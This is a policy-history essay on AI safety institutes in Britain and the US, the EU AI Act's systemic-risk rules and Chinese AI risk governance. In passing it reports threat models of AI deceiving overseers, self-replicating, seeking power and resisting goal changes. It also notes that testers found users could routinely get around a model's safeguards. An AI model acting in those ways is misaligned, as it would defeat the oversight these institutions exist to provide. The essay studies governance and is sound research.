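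Access to unreleased models was mostly improvised. Whittlestone and Clark had expected governments to test what an ordinary customer could buy, and explicitly rejected privileged access to companies' internal technology. In June 2023 Sunak announced that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reports that officials had negotiated that wording but none of the technical details. They didn't know whether they would receive a copy of each model or only a connection to it, or whether the developers could watch the tests.

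British officials first asked for the models' parameters, or weights, so that they could run the models themselves. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that the request had been a mistake.

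Some researchers feared that a company able to watch the institute's tests could learn what they contained and alter its model to conceal unsafe behaviour. Under a compromise, companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, while testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers could ask for the same kind of detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus.

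This compromise weakened one of the government's reasons for having a state institute. In the founding paper, the government argued that only governments can test for national security dangers, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. Under the compromise, testers could use secret knowledge to choose questions and judge the answers, but they couldn't put it into the questions.

The closest precedent for this access was ARC's 2022 test of early versions of GPT-4. The taskforce recruited Christiano to its advisory board and made ARC Evals one of its first partners. It also worked with RAND and the computer security company Trail of Bits. Britain took the general argument for public testing from a broad discussion, and possibly from Whittlestone and Clark, but it got much of its early practical knowledge from groups that had already tested models.

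### The American institute and the international network

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while she was in London for the summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. Biden's order, signed two days before the announcement, had told NIST to develop guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating AI but hadn't mentioned an institute. Officials had either settled on the institute very late or saved the announcement for the summit.

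The American institute looks more like the body Anthropic had described in April than the British one does. It belonged to a standards agency, NIST, and developers would take part voluntarily. NIST already tested AI systems, which gave both Anthropic and the administration an obvious reason to choose it, so the shared choice doesn't show that officials followed Anthropic's advice. TIME put the British budget at about ten times the American one, which implies roughly $13 million for the American institute, slightly less than the increase Anthropic had requested for NIST's AI work.

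The American institute did not get formal access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, more than a year after Sunak's announcement. In October Biden told the institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. The British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude and found that it was better than any other model they had tried at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could routinely get around its safeguards.

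Other countries followed. The British institute had named the United States and Singapore as partners at its launch, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) dates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to 2024 and gives its purpose as sharing resources and conducting joint evaluations. It credits Britain with leading or helping to lead many of the network's activities, and calls the British institute the only one with ample resources. The network therefore spread the institutes' name and methods more widely than the ability to test leading models.

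### Comparison with early theory and older institutions

The institutes examine models, whereas the review boards in Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2013 survey would examine research proposals. The international network also differs from the arms-control agreements Shulman considered, because it is not meant to check whether a country has broken a promise.

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is a closer match. The founding paper warns that people can build powerful AI systems faster than they can learn to make them safe, and promises to support safety research that companies neglect. This use of public money follows the principle almost exactly. But an official could have reached the same view without reading Bostrom, since governments often pay for useful research that industry won't fund.

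Early theory is easiest to recognise in the institute's tests for loss of control. The institute planned to test for deception and replication, and to measure how well AI systems could help create more powerful ones, "which may lead to rapid advancements". I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins the same way. But the institute's other three testing priorities were misuse, the security of AI systems, and social harms such as discrimination and threats to privacy.

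Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants are poor models for the institutes because they can withhold permission to fly or operate. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft until its maker has shown that it is safe, whereas the AI Safety Institute could only report the dangers it found. The institute wrote in its first annual review that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could only take place inside the companies.

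Standards bodies are the better comparison. NIST's face recognition tests also measured commercial products without giving the agency any power to ban them. NIST published its comparisons, so a company with a poor system could lose business, but the British institute often keeps its findings private, citing security and companies' intellectual property. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, but outsiders seldom knew whether a developer had changed anything as a result. Irving admitted that an institute in a purely voluntary system can hardly avoid needing to stay on good terms with companies.

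Some of the institute's staff hoped that governments would eventually use the tests to regulate. The institute was working on capability thresholds that could trigger stricter rules, much as thresholds in company policies trigger safeguards. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them when TIME published its report.

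### From safety to security

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

Britain's institute changed less than its new name suggests. Security had been part of its work from the start, and three of the taskforce's first seven advisers came from national security, including the head of the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ. The AI Security Institute still lists testing leading systems before release among its main activities, and has more than £15 million in grant funding for research. Its current director, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's AI adviser and, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, led the work to establish it. Rajkumar had left the civil service in August 2024. UKTN's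 *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) described him as the institute's co-creator.

The clearest change concerned social harms. The institute's testing priorities in 2023 had included biased outputs and discrimination, but when ministers announced its new name, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the institute further from the problems that had concerned Whittlestone and Clark, and from NIST's best-known work on AI. Its connection to early theory remained, because a model that evades its operators is a security problem as well as a safety problem.

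The American body changed more. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These agreements continue the arrangements the old institute made in 2024. But in June 2026 Trump chose a different agency to lead a new testing programme.

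Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as lead agency for both the early-access framework and the classified hacking tests that determine which models it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

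The order keeps the 2023 approach of having government specialists test unreleased models that companies provide voluntarily, but it concentrates on a narrower threat, cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader move from AI safety, which includes making systems act in line with human values, to security. It also compares the covered models to lasers and sensors, which have civilian and military uses and which governments already control through export agreements. Someone could justify the whole programme on those grounds without mentioning superintelligence.

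The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape examination if developers refuse to take part, agencies define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the danger. The scheme would also store sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems, making those systems attractive to hackers. But the administration has gone beyond voluntary cooperation by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, which the British institute has never had the power to do.

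## Systemic risk in European Union law, 2021–2026

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, whereas most American and British measures depended on companies' cooperation. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must comply, wherever it is based. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no compute threshold and no rules aimed at general-purpose models. Negotiators added both over the next 32 months, and the successive drafts show roughly when outside ideas could have come in.

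### From products to models

The 2021 proposal treated AI much as the EU treats lifts, toys and medical devices, whose makers must show that a product is safe for its intended use before they sell it. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and require that people be told when they are dealing with a system such as a chatbot. It expected high-risk uses to make up 5% to 15% of all applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an account of the negotiations written soon after they ended.

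A language model fits this scheme badly because it has no single intended use. The proposal placed most duties on the company that built a system for a high-risk purpose. A company that supplied a pre-trained model for that system only had to cooperate "as appropriate".

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, under a presidency that rotates every six months. In November 2021, Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the AI Act. The following year, France's presidency included it, applying some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Council adopted a version of this on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council's version left the details for later and let providers avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

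The European Parliament worked more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. Its text of 14 June 2023 regulated foundation models themselves. Developers would have to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, and democratic government. They would also have to register each model in an EU database, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* explains. These rules covered every foundation model, with no stricter tier for the most capable.

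That tier appeared in October 2023, under Spain's presidency. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI* (2023), a statement by a business group and three AI companies, describes a plan with transparency rules for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones. A third tier would have covered general-purpose systems used at scale. Google (2023) asked negotiators to reject the third tier and argued that computation, data and user numbers were unsuitable thresholds. It suggested that the Commission work with industry and AI experts to write a code of practice for the most advanced models.

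In early November, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria for "high-impact" models, each with a numerical threshold, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. France, Germany and Italy then rejected the whole approach. Bareis (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November, and Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes it to pressure from those countries' own AI companies. The three governments preferred "mandatory self-regulation", according to Stanford CRFM (2023). The French developer Mistral had complained loudly about the cost of complying with the Act.

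The Commission offered a weaker compromise that kept two tiers. Negotiators provisionally accepted something close to it after a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) noted that a compromise document from that session classed any model above 10^25 operations as "systemic". The two sides announced a deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

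### What "systemic" means

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance. In the 2008 financial crisis, the failure of some institutions endangered others that had lent to them or held similar assets. The EU responded by creating the European Systemic Risk Board, whose 2010 founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. Supervisors impose stricter requirements on the largest banks because they worry about contagion, in which one bank fails and can't repay a second, which then can't repay a third.

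The Digital Services Act of 2022 applied the phrase "systemic risk" to online platforms. Under Article 34, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services. The article lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being. It doesn't define "systemic". Such risks can arise even when a service is working normally, because its size can make the harm widespread. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* summarises a Commission study of Russian disinformation that proposed a sliding scale, on which more dangerous content needs a smaller audience to count as a systemic risk.

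*Article 3* of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so it depends on what a model can do. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products other companies build on it.

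| Law | Source of the risk | What makes it systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervision, 2010 | Disruption in the financial system | Damage spreads to the wider economy |
| Digital Services Act, 2022 | Very large platforms and search engines | The service has an enormous audience |
| AI Act, 2024 | Capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models | Wide reach or serious harm that can spread through other products |

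The Act therefore keeps part of the idea of contagion, since a flaw in one model can reappear in thousands of products. But banks and platforms face stricter rules because of their current size, whereas a model can face them on the day its developer first offers it, before it has many users.

The new definition is also circular. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a systemic risk is one specific to such capabilities. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, from the International Bar Association, calls this "somewhat tautological". Read strictly, the definition would exclude most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, including bias, disinformation and invented facts, because they had already appeared in smaller models. Self-replication would fit the definition better, but in 2023 nobody had seen a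 model replicate itself.

### How the Act classifies a model

There are two routes into the category. For most developers the important one starts with a count of operations:

1. The developer adds up the computation used to train the model. European Commission's *Recital 111* includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so the total is broader than most outside estimates. It leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions after release.
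2. If the total exceeds 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will, which may be before training ends.
3. The developer can argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, which Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes, this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Safeguards that reduce a risk are not enough.
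4. If the argument fails, the model stays in the category. The Commission must publish a list of all such models and keep it up to date.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and the number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds miss small models distilled from large ones, but the Commission has to notice such a model first, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

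A developer in the category must test its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from hackers. The tests must include adversarial ones, and the developer should run them before first putting the model on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. Developers who publish their models' parameters are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. Biden's order had required developers above its threshold only to report.

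### Why 10^25

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that training computation entered the talks late and that negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. DeepMind had used more than 500 times the lowest figure to train Gopher in 2021, so a threshold of 10^21 would have covered many ordinary research models. No model that existed at the time would have met a threshold of 10^26.

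The Commission has explained the choice of 10^25 only in general terms. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model that meets it costs tens of millions of euros. Recital 111 calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes the threshold as an initial one. Neither document identifies a danger that begins at 10^25 or explains why negotiators chose it over 10^24 or 10^26.

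The European threshold may have been chosen to cover GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold and well below the American one. If negotiators wanted rules for models already on the market, 10^25 was the highest power of ten that would cover GPT-4. Biden's order was aimed at the next generation of models. This explanation of the European threshold fits the Commission's stated purpose, but it is an inference.

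The day after the deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected that even models trained with 10^24 operations posed safety and cybersecurity risks that companies should not manage alone. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, written at GovAI, approved of the word "presumed" because it makes the count a starting point for judgement, but criticised the clause on updating the threshold. That clause requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but efficient chips only make each operation cheaper and don't change what a model can do with 10^25 operations. The Commission had not changed the number by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

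### How independent was the European law?

The Act as a whole has European roots. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, traces it to the Commission's 2018 AI strategy and the High-Level Expert Group that the Commission appointed to advise on that strategy. The Act's first article says its purpose is to improve the EU's internal market, and its rules mostly apply when a company puts a product on that market. MIRI and FHI had no comparable proposal.

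The tier for systemic risk also borrows its structure from other EU laws. As in the Digital Services Act, every provider has basic duties and the largest have more. The provider's right to contest its classification resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law for large technology companies. The figure of 10,000 business users also matches one of that law's tests for whether a company is a "gatekeeper". Sharing both a number and the unit it counts is better evidence of borrowing than sharing a power of ten.

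People connected with the AI safety movement were in contact with Brussels from early on. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a donor to MIRI, sat on the High-Level Expert Group. The institute lobbied from 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems, two years before it published its open letter on pausing AI training. The French presidency's later draft did cover them, but this is weak evidence that the lobbying worked, because others wanted the same thing for different reasons. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued that companies building on someone else's model might be unable to make it safe themselves, which would hold back innovation. A small-business lobby could have made the same argument, since it doesn't depend on concerns about superintelligence.

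The Act's wording is firmer evidence of British influence. The British government's October 2023 definition of frontier AI covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which negotiators had drafted by 7 December, covers those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The EU took part in the Bletchley summit between those dates. The Act's drafters very probably adapted the British definition or a text derived from it.

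The borrowing is even clearer in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. After describing systemic risk in general terms, the recital lists dangers identified by "international approaches" that it does not name. Two documents from autumn 2023 account for nearly all of the list.

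The Bletchley declaration, which the EU signed on 1 November, warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the recital repeats those words exactly. This is the same concern as "loss of control", though the recital doesn't use that phrase. The G7 countries published a code of conduct on 30 October, after the Hiroshima Process talks, in which the Commission took part. The code covers weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, and disinformation. The recital lists the same dangers in the same order and in much of the same language. Both lists end with a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, which is the closest the Act comes to the financial meaning of systemic risk.

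The G7 list follows the White House commitments of July 2023, which listed weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication and social harms in that order. The item on self-replication most likely came from ARC's test of GPT-4. The idea therefore seems to have passed from a small testing group to American companies and officials, then to the G7, and then into European law in about nine months. By the time it reached Brussels, it was part of an agreed diplomatic text, and a drafter could have copied it without knowing where it came from.

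The compute threshold probably came from the same circles, but the evidence is weaker. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits GovAI with suggesting that lawmakers regulate capable models by computation, but its footnote cites only a study of how much computation past models had used. There is better documentation for the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which did propose a threshold. Biden signed his order five weeks before the negotiators settled on their threshold. Both the paper and the order were public and widely discussed.

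Parliament's text of June 2023 is perhaps the best guide to what the EU would have done without these influences. It required developers to test foundation models and reduce their risks, so the EU was already moving towards duties on model developers. It dealt mainly with fundamental rights, democracy, the environment and copyright, and had no separate tier for the most capable models. Negotiators who later wanted one could have defined it by user numbers, as the Digital Services Act does. The evidence supports a European origin for the decision to regulate models by law and for most of the duties, but not for the measure of computation or the passages on control and replication.

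### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. The EU had used similar codes for hate speech and disinformation, when it wanted companies to agree on details that legislators could not settle in advance. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of rules for foundation models, but the Act used a code to supplement legal rules.

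The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They wrote several drafts, taking comments from about 1,000 interested parties. They missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July.

Nine of the code's chairs and vice-chairs drafted its chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, led the work on technical safeguards. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald led the work on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the work on companies' internal governance. The vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel. Rajkumar had helped create Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Anderljung was first author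 on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote California's report on frontier AI policy, was a vice-chair for another part of the code.

Given those names, it is unsurprising that the chapter follows the design of the responsible scaling policies that companies had been publishing since September 2023. A company that signs it must write a safety and security framework that defines tiers of risk by what its models can do. The company must test each model against those tiers, apply stronger safeguards at higher tiers, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead.

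Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These also match the categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which graded models on weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. The code's description of loss of control includes self-replication, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to one's goals, most of which Omohundro predicted in 2007 and 2008. Early theory thus shaped the threat model of a document with legal effect, through people who had spent years on more recent research.

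The code adds a public authority with the power to object, which the companies' own policies lacked. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, along with a report on each model before release. The Act also requires the code's measures to take account of a risk's severity and probability. Koessler and colleagues thought companies could meet this requirement by setting explicit limits on acceptable risk. But the signatories still define their own risk tiers, much as they do under California's SB 53.

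OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's overall maximum of 7%, reported in Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), applies to banned uses of AI.

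The Commission has said it prefers to settle problems in private. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office had mostly held technical discussions with companies during the first year and expected to hold more after August 2026. It would use its formal powers when those discussions were not enough. This resembles the British institute's dependence on good relations with developers, except that the AI Office can fine them.

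Some of the law also remains unsettled. The Commission has issued guidelines on which models the rules cover. These set out how it intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's original proposal for the Act included the duties for high-risk systems, and negotiators later added the rules for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July meant to simplify the rules, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

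## AI risk policy in China, 2017–2026

The European Union's negotiators attended summits with British and American officials and reused their phrases. China's regulators started earlier and had less contact with those officials. The Chinese government promised "controllable" AI in 2017 and had binding rules on algorithms by 2022. In 2024, a national standards committee listed AI seizing control from people as a risk. Some of these ideas developed in China and some came from abroad, but a translation problem makes it hard to tell which.

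### One word for safety and security

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), from China's cabinet, the State Council, is mostly an industrial strategy to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also promises the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" and calls for an early warning mechanism, methods for testing AI systems and ways of handling emergencies. It expects AI to affect employment first and social ethics in the longer term. It names "robot alienation" as a problem for international study but doesn't explain the phrase.

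Other passages of the English version have "secure and controllable" instead. The translators had to choose, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant. He thinks that when Communist Party leaders spoke of safe and controllable AI in those years, they mostly meant national security and China's own control of the technology.

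The Chinese terms for cybersecurity and data security also contain *anquan*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, compares AI *anquan* with those two older fields in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety governance. A Chinese reader can take all three as branches of one subject, while an English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation may think of Bostrom. Conversely, a Chinese text that used *anquan* for both "safety" and "security" would hide Britain's change from an AI Safety Institute to an AI Security Institute.

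In June 2019 a government committee of experts published eight principles for AI, *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance Principles for the New Generation of AI"). One was that AI should be *anquan* and controllable. The others included fairness, respect for privacy, and "agile governance", meaning that rules should adapt quickly as technology changes. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee went further and called for people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". That wording doesn't depend on the meaning of *anquan*, and Sheehan calls it the first hint that concern about the most advanced AI had entered policy. But the guidance was non-binding and came from a single ministry.

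Some Chinese scientists had already taken up the older theory. In 2021 Gao Wen, director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that a system able to improve itself could set off an intelligence explosion, with catastrophic results unless people took countermeasures. When Sheehan wrote in August 2024, Gao was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body.

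### Registration and assessment before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, wrote the first two binding rules. One covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or news that people see. The other covers deepfakes and other synthetic media. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider has to enter its algorithm in a state registry. The filing covers the type of algorithm, its field of use and the provider's own assessment of it. Providers of synthetic media also have to label it conspicuously.

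In August 2023 the CAC's Interim Measures extended this approach to chatbots and other generative AI. Article 17 requires providers of influential public services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They must show that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard of April 2025 divides these aims into 31 categories of risk and sets numerical criteria.

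China's compulsory pre-release review was in place three months before Britain opened an institute that could only ask companies to cooperate. The Chinese assessors mainly want to know what a finished service will tell its users, so a model that could help with a weapon may pass if it reliably refuses to. A dangerous-capability evaluation, such as ARC's test of GPT-4, is meant to reveal abilities that refusals can hide.

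The two approaches also cover different models. The Chinese rules cover a modest chatbot with a large audience but not a much more capable model that a company uses only internally. Here they are closer to the EU's Digital Services Act than to a compute threshold.

CAICT has moved part of the way towards testing capabilities. In November 2025 it reported on 15 models that write code and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often someone without training could get complete attack code from the models. CAICT referred to risk frameworks from the EU, Britain and major AI developers, so this test isn't good evidence that China developed the idea independently.

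### Catastrophic risk in official texts

After 2023, warnings about disaster and loss of control appeared in more authoritative documents.

| Date | Text | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, announced by President Xi Jinping | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| July 2024 | Decision of the party's Third Plenum | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
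| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, version 1.0 | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | Lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework, version 2.0 | AI "vying with humanity for control" |

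The line about human control in Xi's initiative can't have come from the Bletchley summit, because Xi announced the initiative a few weeks before the summit and the line closely follows the ministry committee's line of 2021. The initiative also kept the vocabulary of 2017. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), on managing AI risk, quotes the initiative's call to improve the *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI.

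Western analysts paid close attention to the plenum decision's call for an AI safety oversight system because party leaders use such meetings to set economic and social policy for the next five years. The 2017 plan, however, already had a section headed "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system". Both Chinese texts use *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so the apparent change from security to safety comes from the translators.

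The 2017 section dealt with state secrets, employment, privacy and the misuse of data. In 2024 the party instead put the new AI clause in a passage on threats to public safety, after food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats in mind, though he can't say which. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A provincial official came closer to Western concerns in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, by calling for research to keep large general-purpose models controllable.

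Two months later, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which was much more specific. TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. Omohundro had predicted most of this in 2008, though his argument didn't require self-awareness. The warning is one sentence at the end of a long list of risks that includes biased data, fake news and foreign export restrictions. The framework's table matching risks with technical measures lists only one remedy for it, emergency controls on AI used in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas.

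Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework gave more space to loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning of sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond anyone's expectations, which resembles the idea of an intelligence explosion. TC260 and its co-publisher, China's national computer emergency centre, added preventing loss of control to their governing principles. They said that people should make the final decision at critical stages, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a new five-level risk scale that takes account of where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

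In version 2.0, "loss of control" means both AI escaping human authority and weapons knowledge spreading through AI models to terrorists. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore exaggerate official interest in AI escaping human authority. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the document and expect binding rules to remain focused mainly on controlling political content.

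### Borrowed words and borrowed frameworks

The 2024 framework's clause on weapons clearly draws on a foreign source, Biden's executive order of October 2023. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill "non-experts" need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then described cyberattacks on "a wide range of potential targets" through the automatic discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Biden's order uses the same four verbs in the same sequence, then describes the same kind of cyberattack on "a wide range of potential targets". TC260 also put the clause under a heading about dual-use technology, and Biden's order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models".

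TC260's drafters almost certainly worked from the order or from something based on it, because the framework lists the items in the same sequence. A translator might have chosen familiar American phrases for the English version, but that wouldn't explain the sequence. Anderljung and colleagues, whose paper probably influenced the order, had written only "design and synthesize". The White House added the other two verbs, so the wording most likely reached Beijing through the US government. TC260 left out radiological weapons, added missiles, and wrote a separate passage on control instead of copying the order's clause about deception.

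TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold. This is the closest the framework comes to an American compute threshold, but it specifies neither a number nor how to measure reasoning. The drafters may have had Biden's order in mind here too, or they may have been extending China's own registry, since the same sentence would register systems used in particular industries.

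Chinese researchers borrowed the company safety framework more openly. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated research centre, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a safety framework for other developers to adopt. In it, a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger protection and more oversight. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead a developer to restrict further work or withhold the model. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Anthropic had published the same arrangement of capability thresholds and safeguards in 2023, and the Chinese framework's tests for biological knowledge include existing American benchmarks.

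The colours also suit Chinese political language. Party officials use "bottom-line thinking" to mean preparing for the worst outcome. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng Chunlu, 2025), a paper from the Central Party School, applies this principle to an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl and derives safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems from it. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to defend thresholds without citing Anthropic or METR. Foreign companies had already adopted thresholds when Weng wrote, however, so the paper doesn't show that China would have invented them independently.

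Chinese AI companies have made safety commitments but published little about their safety work. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the international Seoul commitments. Zhang and colleagues report that none of those three had published the safety framework they promised, though several foreign signatories hadn't either. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but hasn't released the results.

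### Emergency planning

China's emergency planning for AI draws on the national system it has had since the early 2000s for disasters, accidents and epidemics. The Emergency Response Law divides that work into four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. TC260 applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines that it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

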